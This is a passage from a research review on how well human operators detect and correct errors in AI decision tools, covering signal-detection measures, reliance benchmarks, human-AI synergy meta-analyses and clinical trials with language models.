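Institutions also expect operators to notice when a tool treats people unfairly. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that oversight is effective only if people reliably detect errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They apply signal detection theory to both kinds of error, and ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect the ability to detect an error and which affect readiness to report it. For example, time pressure might reduce ability, while fear of annoying a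 manager might reduce readiness, and these problems would need different remedies.

An operator's objection to an inaccurate output can be scored as a hit by checking the output against the correct decision, but scoring an objection to an unfair output first requires choosing a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues about a tool that picks candidates for job interviews. The tool's provider regards the selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's (30% ÷ 40%), so the selection is unfair by the provider's standard. The person overseeing the tool may see the same numbers and judge that the process was fair.

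If the overseer stays silent, that is a miss by the provider's standard but a correct acceptance by the overseer's own, so the same behaviour would give a different d′ under each. The law does not clearly settle which standard to use. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition, and that an overseer who must protect candidates' rights would have to follow the law rather than the provider's 80% rule.

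Unfairness may also be invisible in a single case. Each of the seven invitations and 13 rejections could look reasonable, and an operator who sees one candidate at a time has nothing to compare. Even the full list is weak evidence of bias. If the tool had drawn seven names at random from the 20, it would have picked fewer women than men half the time, and every such result falls below the 80% line. An overseer who objected each time would raise many false alarms about an unbiased tool. Someone who reviews hundreds of decisions together is much more likely to detect a real pattern, so this kind of error detection may suit an auditor better than the operator.

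### Few errors, uneven errors and partial errors

Estimates of d′ for one person are imprecise because most people encounter few errors. Even with 26 planted errors, an expert with the average rates in the EduPanel study would have a 95% confidence interval for d′ from roughly 0.5 to 1.7. The number of errors therefore matters a great deal in a test meant to certify individuals.

d′ also has no finite value for people who catch every error or never raise a false alarm, because z(100%) and z(0%) are infinite. A common correction, which Peh and colleagues describe, adds one half to the number of objections and one to the number of outputs when calculating each rate. This can produce odd results. Caseworker B, who accepted all 10 wrong and all 90 right recommendations, would get corrected rates of 4.5% and 0.5% and a d′ of 0.85, despite never objecting. Peh and colleagues advise combining several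 tasks before estimating a person's d′.

The formulas also assume that impressions from wrong outputs vary as much as those from right ones, which is doubtful when some mistakes are glaring and others subtle, as in the EduPanel study. Suppose impressions from wrong outputs average one standard deviation higher than those from right ones, but vary one and a half times as much. An operator who objects to 10% of right advice would then have a d′ of 1.09. If the operator only lowered their threshold, so that they objected to 50% of right advice, their d′ would fall to 0.67. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for graded ratings of doubt and calculating the area under the ROC curve, as Dong and colleagues did.

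Many outputs are partly right and partly wrong. A tool may name the right disease but the wrong stage, or write a page of sound advice that includes one invented fact. Dong and colleagues treated AI scores within one point of the correct score as right, so an expert who objected to a score that was one point too high was counted as raising a false alarm. They left out six unaltered scores that were more than one point off. With longer outputs, researchers can score each statement separately, so that an operator gets credit for objecting to the invented fact but not for rejecting the whole page because of its tone.

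## How well an ideal operator could have done

Operators score lower on both detection ability and RSR when they accept wrong advice, even if nothing they could see showed that it was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to this, using the example of two loan applications that are identical in every detail. The tool advises that both applicants are unlikely to default, and a loan officer follows the advice both times. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual measures, the officer relied on the tool appropriately in one case and over-relied on it in the other, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

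Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded reliance*, because it depends on how each case turns out. They prefer *strategy-graded reliance*, under which following advice is appropriate if the tool was more likely than the operator to be right, given what the operator knew at the time. Suppose an operator is right 60% of the time and the tool 99.999% of the time. An operator who is unsure should follow the tool, even if it turns out to be wrong in that rare case. The physicians who followed CORA's advice when its citations seemed to support it could defend their choice similarly, since such citations were a useful sign that the advice was right.

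### The argument for a different standard

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into something researchers can calculate. Their argument has five steps:

1. Operators decide without knowing the correct answer. They have the facts of the case, their own provisional answer and the tool's advice.
2. If the provisional answer matches the advice, following the tool and following oneself lead to the same decision. Reliance can therefore be judged only when the two differ.
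3. When they differ, the operator is choosing between two recommendations. The best choice is the one with the higher expected payoff, given everything the operator can see.
4. Nobody with the same information and the same two options can do better on average than a person who always makes that choice. Researchers should compare real operators with this ideal person, who will sometimes be wrong.
5. A real operator can fall short by following the tool too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. These faults have different causes and may need different remedies.

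The argument assumes that operators form their own view and look at the advice before deciding. An operator who ignores the tool, or copies its advice without thinking, is not weighing two recommendations.

Guo and colleagues also see a contradiction in the usual way of counting errors. In many experiments, people with a tool do better than people alone but worse than the tool alone, which suggests that they should follow the tool more. Yet most of the errors counted come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less.

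### Baseline, benchmark and two kinds of loss

The framework's score can be one point for each correct decision, or it can penalise some errors more than others.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | γ | Share of disagreements in which the operator goes with the tool |
| Rational baseline | R∅ | Score of the operator alone or the tool alone, whichever is higher |
| Rational benchmark | R | Average score of an ideal operator, who makes the best use of the available information |
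| Value of rational complementation | Δ = R − R∅ | The most that combining operator and tool could add |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Rᵐ | Best possible score at the real operator's reliance level |
| Behavioural performance | B | The real operator's score |

To find Rᵐ, researchers rank the disagreements by how much better the tool's answer is expected to be than the operator's. They then let the ideal operator follow the tool from the top of the list until the reliance level matches the real operator's. This divides the shortfall in two:

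reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

*Reliance loss* comes from following the tool too often or too rarely, and *discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues measure both in lost payoff because a reliance level far from the ideal may barely reduce the payoff if the operator and the tool are about equally good.

Suppose an operator and a tool judge 100 scans. Both are right on 60, only the tool on 20, only the operator on 10, and neither on 10. The tool alone scores 80% and the operator alone 70%, so the baseline is 80%. Half of the 30 disagreements concern sharp scans and half concern blurred ones:

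| | Only the tool is right | Only the operator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp scans | 14 | 1 |
| Blurred scans | 6 | 9 |

An ideal operator follows the tool on the sharp scans and keeps their own answer on the blurred ones, which gives 60 + 14 + 9 = 83 correct decisions. The benchmark is therefore 83%, and Δ is 3 points. The next table compares this operator with four others who ignore the blur. It shows losses in percentage points, before dividing by Δ.

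| Operator | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50% | 83% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the tool on a random half of disagreements | 50% | 75% | 0 | 8 |
| Follows the tool on a random 80% of disagreements | 80% | 78% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Always follows the tool | 100% | 80% | 3 | 0 |
| Never follows the tool | 0% | 70% | 13 | 0 |

The operator who follows the tool on a random half of disagreements has the ideal reliance level but scores 5 points lower than someone who accepts everything. All of the loss comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the tool. Learning that the tool performs poorly on blurred scans would raise this operator's score by 8 points.

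For people who ignore the blur, the score rises steadily with reliance, so their best policy is to accept all advice. The framework would classify them as over-relying because it compares them with someone who uses the cue. The example also shows the same contradiction. The operator who follows the tool 80% of the time appears to over-rely, accepting wrong advice in 8 disagreements and rejecting right advice in 4, but would gain 2 points by always following the tool.

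Even the ideal operator rejects six correct recommendations and accepts one wrong one. That gives a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 90%, although no better choice was available.

Discrimination loss can also mislead, because a small loss does not necessarily mean a high d′. An operator who always follows the tool has no discrimination loss, despite making no attempt to tell good advice from bad.

### Three experiments re-analysed

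Guo and colleagues applied their measures to three published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with the tool's answer presented in five different ways. The tool alone did better than participants in almost every condition. The benchmark was only slightly above the tool's score, so even participants who made the best use of the advice could not have beaten the tool by much. This made the experiment poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together.

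Participants who learned the tool's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap explaining its answer, and a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people judge when the tool was likely to do better than they would. This is doubtful, because the figure was the same for every review. These participants also accepted the most advice, and in the scan example discrimination loss shrinks as people accept more, even if they choose at random which advice to accept.

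The results were different for an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from a law-school admission test and a tool about as accurate as they were. People using the tool did better than people or the tool alone, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to over-rely on the tool. The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the tool more often than an ideal operator would, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and they achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. If this is right, explanations would need to show people which answers are likely to be wrong, and reducing their general trust in the tool would help little.

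Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also often chose the wrong cases to override. They overrode the tool in 30.5% of trials, and its advice was right in most of these (20.8% of all trials).

The third re-analysis used predictions of re-arrest that Fogliato and colleagues had collected from online participants before their study with veterinary radiologists. Some participants saw the tool's advice from the start, and others answered before seeing it. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found less reliance loss among those who answered first, but slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the tool. This comparison is uncertain because the framework requires an independent human answer for each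 case, and people who saw the advice from the start did not give one.

### Estimating what was possible

These results also depend on how researchers estimate the benchmark. With a simple cue such as blur, they can count how often the tool and the operator are each right with and without blur. But each hotel review or test question is unique, and the data contain only one correct answer for each. If researchers treat such data as a complete description of the task, their ideal operator will pick the right side of every disagreement. This again judges operators by hindsight, and it would raise the benchmark in the scan example from 83% to 90%.

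Guo and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and check the result on cases they had set aside. Their main results use the upper bound, though they say their conclusions also hold with the lower bound. The main figures for the law-school questions probably overstate how much better participants could have done.

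In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to measure how much useful information each party's decisions contain. Zero on their scale is the best score possible without knowing anything about the individual case. They analysed judgements by 5,524 people about whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the total value of the available information, and unaided people's decisions contained about 15%. When people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30%, so they left out much of the information in those predictions.

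The same method can help to choose a tool. In an experiment with 421 online participants, the researchers compared two equally accurate models for predicting house prices. One used two facts about each house that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. This model could add more to what participants already knew, and it reduced their average error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The difference is small, and the researchers designed the experiment to give one model this advantage, but the result suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much a tool will help.

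### Experiments that cannot show bias

Comparing participants with an ideal person who has the same information is fair only if that information is enough to work out the best answer. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that many experiments do not meet this condition and so cannot show that participants were biased. Participants need to know what answers are possible, how researchers will score those answers, and enough about how the evidence relates to the truth to choose the best one.

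*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes an imaginary study of flight booking. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is not. For each flight they see some details, the tool's prediction and its confidence, and they know the tool is right 80% of the time. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, so the study's researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

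Participants do not know how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence score takes account of which answer the tool gave. Suppose the tool predicts a delay for a third of flights, and is correct for half of those and 95% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but a participant who knows only that figure cannot work out that half of its predictions of delay are wrong. Accepting a false prediction of delay is therefore not a sign of poor judgement.

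When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the point at which they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four kinds of loss:

| Kind of loss | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior loss | Starting with the wrong expectation | Thinking delays are rarer than the study's information indicates |
| Receiver loss | Misreading the evidence | Misunderstanding the confidence score |
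| Updating loss | Giving the evidence the wrong weight | Barely changing one's mind after a strong warning |
| Optimisation loss | Choosing badly despite sound beliefs | Booking a flight that one believes will probably be delayed |

Separating them usually requires asking participants extra questions before they choose, such as how likely they think a delay is. Participants may also misunderstand the task, even when the instructions are complete.

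Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to identify the best answer, and 3 of those did so only in some conditions. Only 7 of the 39 consistently analysed decisions with the same scoring rule they had used to pay participants, and 14 paid a flat fee.

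An underspecified experiment can still be useful. Researchers who randomly assign people to work with or without a tool can show that the tool raised accuracy, but they cannot conclude that the people without it reasoned badly. A count of how often people accepted wrong advice is still a valid description of what they did, even if it is not evidence of a bias.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) supports the criticism with a review of 74 studies. Only 10 included a condition in which participants saw the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice, so participants had little chance to discover where the tool failed.

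The criticism applies less clearly to professionals. Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on participants' own knowledge are also testing whether the participants' beliefs match the study's data. That may be part of the purpose when the participants are radiologists, since a competent radiologist should know roughly how common cancer is among the people being screened. But even an expert cannot know how often an unfamiliar tool makes mistakes without being told or having had a chance to learn it.

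### Unknown payoffs and unfamiliar tools

The benchmark depends on how bad each kind of error is, and few workplaces have agreed on that. In the scan example, every error counted equally. Suppose that in all 30 disagreements the tool says "cancer" and the operator says "healthy". On the 15 blurred scans, operators who keep their own answer avoid nine needless recalls but miss six cancers. If a missed cancer is more than 1.5 times as bad as a needless recall, the ideal operator should follow the tool on these scans too. The ideal reliance level then rises from 50% to 100%, and an operator who was ideal before now relies on the tool too little. Doctors can easily disagree by this much, as did the clinicians who suggested thresholds for ovarian surgery.

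A partial solution, from Guo and colleagues' 2025 paper, is to check whether one tool adds more information than another under a wide range of payoffs. If the same tool always adds more, this can settle which one to buy. If the ranking changes with the payoff, someone still has to decide how bad each error is.

An ideal operator also knows how the tool's output relates to the truth. Real operators seldom do, because developers change their tools and people use them for new kinds of cases. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse what a rational person can gain without this knowledge. In their model, the person and the AI each predict a number, with some error. A person who knows the full relationship can benefit from any new information in the AI's prediction, but one who knows only that the AI tracks the truth to some minimum degree also has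 to consider whether the AI's errors are similar to their own.

If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, the person can always expect to improve by adjusting slightly in response to the AI. If they tend to err in the same direction, the person can be sure of improving only if

*k* < δ × *e*

where *k* is the highest covariance between their errors that the person considers possible, δ is the lowest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and *e* is the share of the variance in the person's own predictions that is due to error. With δ = 0.4 and *e* = 25%, *k* must be below 0.1. For a more skilled person with *e* = 10%, it must be below 0.04. The better people are at the task, the harder it is for them to be sure that the AI will help.

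Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social-science questions, and found that both tended to err in the same direction. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced this tendency but did not consistently remove it. Byun and Wilder's standard is strict because it requires an improvement in every situation the person considers possible. Someone willing to risk doing worse could use the AI more. Still, an operator who scores below the benchmark may have been reasonably cautious about a tool whose quality they did not know.

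In other respects the benchmark may be too low. The ideal operator can only choose between their own first answer and the tool's, so they cannot get the ten scans right on which both are wrong. A real doctor might order another test. The benchmark also reflects only the information that researchers have recorded. A judge who notices remorse, or a doctor who has talked to the patient, may know something useful that the ideal operator does not, and could in principle do better than the benchmark.

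The outcome affects patients and defendants whether or not the operator could have foreseen it. The ideal operator in the scan example is still wrong on 17 of the 100 scans, and a hospital deciding whether to use the tool needs to know that number. Using the cue perfectly adds only three points to the tool's score, so any further improvement has to come from a better tool or more information about each patient. It is unfair to blame operators for missing an error when nothing they can see distinguishes wrong advice from right, but the hospital also cannot rely on them to catch it.

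## Operators with a tool compared with either working alone

The benchmark of an ideal operator shows how much a person could add to a tool. To measure how much people actually add, researchers have to test the operator alone, the tool alone and the operator using the tool on the same task. *Augmentation* means that operators do better with the tool than without it. *Synergy*, which some researchers call complementarity, means that operator and tool do better together than either does alone. In the prostate-scan study by Twilt and colleagues, the tool improved the radiologists' results but did even better on its own, so there was augmentation but no synergy.

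Augmentation says little about an operator's judgement, because anyone less accurate than the tool can improve by copying it, as caseworker B did. Comparing the pair with the tool alone is more revealing, because the two scores can differ only where the operator departed from the advice:

correct decisions by the pair = tool's correct decisions + tool's errors that the operator avoided − correct advice that the operator replaced with a wrong answer

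If an operator with a tool does worse than the tool alone, the operator's changes lower accuracy on balance. For example, the physicians Chanda and colleagues tested scored 82.6% with CORA, while CORA alone scored 87.5%.

### A hundred experiments with older tools

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many of the experiments tested several designs or outcomes, so there were 370 results. The paper puts them on one scale using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If people's scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points.

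| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy when creating | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where humans were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

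"Deciding" here means choosing from a fixed set of options, and "creating" means producing something open-ended, such as text or an image. Only 34 of the results were for creating, and the gain they showed could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that a person can hand over to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had the final say. Operators of AI decision tools usually work this way too, so the −0.27 for deciding is more relevant to them.

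The result depended most on whether the person or the tool was better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which the tool was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the tool, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the tool, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer. They did not test this, but the people classifying birds must have had some ability to tell good advice from bad. If they had settled every disagreement with the tool by tossing a coin, their expected score would have been 77%, halfway between their own and the tool's.

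The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The method also puts the operator and tool together at a slight disadvantage, because it compares their joint score with the better of their two separate scores, which may be higher partly by luck.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most did not involve generative AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI only, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. In the October 2026 results, which cover 420 peer-reviewed papers, augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). With outlying experiments removed, synergy was still negative, at −0.20.

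Newer technology has therefore not changed the overall pattern, although many of these papers probably don't cover the most recent models because peer review takes time. The estimate for synergy also comes from only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. The other experiments can show that people did better with the AI, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done without them.

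### Learning when to trust the tool

People may do badly in these experiments partly because they have no chance to learn. The review by Berger and colleagues, revised in August 2026, covered the 74 studies in the first meta-analysis, only 10 of which told participants the correct answer after each case. The table gives their estimates of synergy with and without such feedback, with 95% intervals:

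| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Only where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback seemed to matter mainly when the AI also explained its advice, perhaps because a person who sees an explanation and then the correct answer can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong advice. Without the correct answer, an explanation may only make the advice more convincing.

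The evidence for this is still weak. The 0.30 comes from 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may also have had tasks that were easier to learn. Feedback was still associated with higher synergy when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other known differences between the studies, one at a time. Most studies reported only an average over the whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow people case by case, participants gradually learned to follow a tool that was better than they were, but only when they had useful clues about when to do so.

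Many operators, including bail commissioners and screening radiologists, work in conditions closer to those in the experiments without feedback. A hospital could partly make up for the lack of feedback by letting operators practise with the tool on past cases whose outcomes are known.

### No free lunch

There is also a mathematical reason why operators need to know how their own errors relate to the tool's. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider a person and a tool that are both *calibrated*. This means that among all the cases to which either of them gives a 90% chance of disease, 90% of the patients do have the disease. One might expect two such honest estimates to be easy to combine. An example with 64 patients, built by the method in their proof, shows why they may not be:

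| Patients | True condition | Doctor's estimate | Tool's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Disease | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | Disease | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | Healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 27 | Disease | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | Disease | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 90% |

The doctor gives a 90% chance to 30 patients, 27 of whom have the disease, and a 40% chance to five, two of whom have it. The same is true of the tool, so both are calibrated. If any estimate above 50% counts as a diagnosis of disease, the doctor and the tool are each correct for 59 patients.

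Suppose the doctor averages their own estimate with the tool's. The average is above 50% for every patient, so the doctor diagnoses the disease in all 64 and is right about 58. Using whichever estimate is more confident gives the same result. Both methods do worse than the doctor or the tool alone.

Peng and colleagues prove that any fixed rule for turning the two estimates into a yes-or-no answer will do worse than both parties on some set of cases, unless it always follows the same party. Their proof starts with a pair of estimates on which the rule disagrees with the doctor. They construct cases in which the rule's answer to that pair is always wrong, and add others that keep both parties calibrated. They do the same for the tool, then merge the two sets. In the example, the pair is 90% from one party and 40% from the other.

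The theorem leaves a guarantee for only one form of collaboration, in which one party makes the decisions and the other overrides them only when certain. In the example, if the tool decides and the doctor overrides it only with an estimate of 100%, they are right about 61 patients. When a calibrated doctor gives an estimate of 100%, the doctor is always right, whatever the tool's answer. An estimate of 95% is not enough, because the doctor may be right 95% of the time overall but much less often when the tool's answer is different. In practice, this means leaving most decisions to one party and asking the other to catch obvious errors. The guarantee is weaker for real operators, who sometimes feel certain and are wrong.

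A pair can do better still by learning from past cases which outcome each combination of estimates predicts. Anyone who had seen the outcomes of similar patients would know that estimates of 90% from one and 40% from the other mean the patient is healthy, and would get all 64 right. To learn such patterns, a hospital has to record the doctor's own answer, the tool's answer and the outcome. Feedback teaches individual operators the same patterns, but less precisely.

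The theorem shows what can go wrong, but not how often. Berger and colleagues note that statistical combinations of independent human and AI judgements have often done better than either alone. The theorem also applies only to yes-or-no answers scored by the number of errors. If the doctor and the tool each report a probability, and researchers score it by its squared distance from the truth, the average of the two never does worse than the less accurate one.

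### Trials with language models

Several trials have compared doctors, language models and the two together on written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did barely better than those without it, although GPT-4 alone did much better than both. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases to test whether a different way of working together would help. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases.

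| Trial | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two rows are scores for the quality of the whole diagnosis, given as medians in the first row and means in the second. The third row is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was among the three that the doctor or model named.

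Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, list where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise both. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Some saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own and scored 85%. The others answered first and scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they saw the model's analysis. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. Those who answered first improved their final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test that mattered most for treatment, in 52 cases and did worse on them in 12.

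The physicians did not do significantly worse than the model alone, but the researchers scored only 30 of the model's own answers, so the trial is weak evidence that physicians and model were equally good. It also gives no sign of synergy. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working for the improvement on the earlier trial. That is plausible, but they had no group using ordinary GPT-4, and fewer of their physicians were new to generative AI (8%, compared with 32% in the earlier trial).

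The trial also found a problem with asking the physician to answer first. Those physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the model seems to have copied from them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. The model's answer is less useful as a second opinion if it repeats the physician's, and its agreement could make the physician wrongly confident.

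In the kidney trial, the main loss came from doctors not taking good advice. When GPT-5 was right and their first answer was wrong, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only 1 of 69 right first answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 was also right, so this figure doesn't measure how well doctors resisted bad advice.

The doctors who used GPT-5 scored 25% before they saw its suggestions, compared with 37% for the group without it. The GPT-5 group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the gap may be partly chance. Either way, the rise from 25% to 58% probably overstates the benefit, and the 20-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure.

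In a large trial in ordinary practice, a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but made no significant difference to patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

### What an operator adds when the tool is usually better

On written cases, current models can be well ahead of doctors. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison on 149 primary-care cases, the language model Opus scored 90 out of 100 for its choice of diagnostic tests and other investigations, and physicians scored 67. An operator can still improve on such a tool, but the standard is demanding. Suppose the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The operator replaces a share *H* of its wrong answers with right ones, and a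 share *F* of its right answers with wrong ones. The pair does better than the tool alone only if

*H* ÷ *F* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

To make the final decisions more accurate than the tool's own, an operator must be more than 3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one if the tool is wrong in 25% of cases, and more than 19 times as likely if it is wrong in 5%. An operator who spoils 2% of right answers therefore needs to correct more than 6% of the errors at the 25% error rate and more than 38% at the 5% rate. If the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, even correcting every error would not make up for spoiling 2% of the right answers.

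This favours operators who step in only when an error is obvious, an arrangement that Peng and colleagues' theorem also supports. Such operators will miss many subtle mistakes but will rarely make things worse.

Accuracy may be the wrong measure, however, if some errors are much worse than others. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average. Suppose an operator wrongly overrides the AI on 20 minor decisions but prevents one error that would have done 50 times as much harm as each of those. The pair makes 19 more errors than the AI would have made alone, but does less harm in total.

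Operators can also contribute facts. A written case gives the doctor and the model the same information, already selected and ordered. In a clinic, someone has to talk to the patient, examine them and decide what to test. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial took these skills for granted, so it left out work where doctors may add the most. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-4o scored 57% alone and 92% after receiving context from an expert. Such input can also do harm, for example when the model copies a doctor's mistaken diagnosis. It may be safer to give the model the doctor's findings first and the doctor's opinion later, or not at all.

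Operators and tools can also divide the work. In the 2026 meta-analysis, synergy was higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. A simple way to divide writing is for the AI to draft and the person to edit. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations of end-of-life care. About 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or more for medical validity, compared with 65% of explanations by physicians alone and 53% by the AI alone. This was a small study of written scenarios at one hospital, but it fits the earlier finding that human-AI pairs do better at creating than at deciding.

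Conversation may also help with decisions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People scored 55.5% alone, and GPT-4o scored 71%. When people could discuss the questions with GPT-4o, their scores rose by about 24 percentage points, to more than GPT-4o scored alone. They gained about 16 points even with a weak model that scored 39% by itself. Some of these gains may come from asking a model the same question several times, which might also improve the model's own score.

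Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw a fixed recommendation and could not ask about it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. On law-school admission questions, pairs did better than either people or the AI alone, but this advantage did not extend beyond the questions in the experiment. A pair's success with fixed advice can therefore depend heavily on how often the tool is right.

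In the conversation data, people who were good at solving problems alone also tended to do well with the AI, but the estimated correlation between the two abilities was at most 0.64. People whose messages showed more awareness of what the AI knew and needed to be told did better with it, but no better alone.

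## What trained professionals do when the advice is wrong

An operator can improve on a good tool only by catching its errors. Good tools make few errors, so researchers plant some to have enough to study. They give professionals advice that is wrong in some cases, then compare their results with those of colleagues who received sound advice or none.

### What each comparison isolates

| People given wrong advice, compared with | What the difference measures |
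|---|---|
| People given right advice | The harm done by wrong advice plus the help they missed |
| People given no advice | The harm alone |
| People given the same wrong advice by a human | Whether it matters that the advice came from a machine |

Several of the experiments below have no group without advice, but *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) also measured how clinicians did without it. In the study, 259 clinicians in nine US states were asked how they would treat patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient. They made these decisions for three patients without the tool and then for six with it. On a set of conditions for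 which nearly all of the tool's predictions were wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without the predictions and 50% of the time with them.

Clinicians who saw wrong advice were wrong half the time, but they would probably have been wrong on 38 of every 100 decisions anyway, so the advice added about 12 percentage points to their error rate. On harder cases, the share of errors unrelated to advice can be larger. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working without advice chose the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%).

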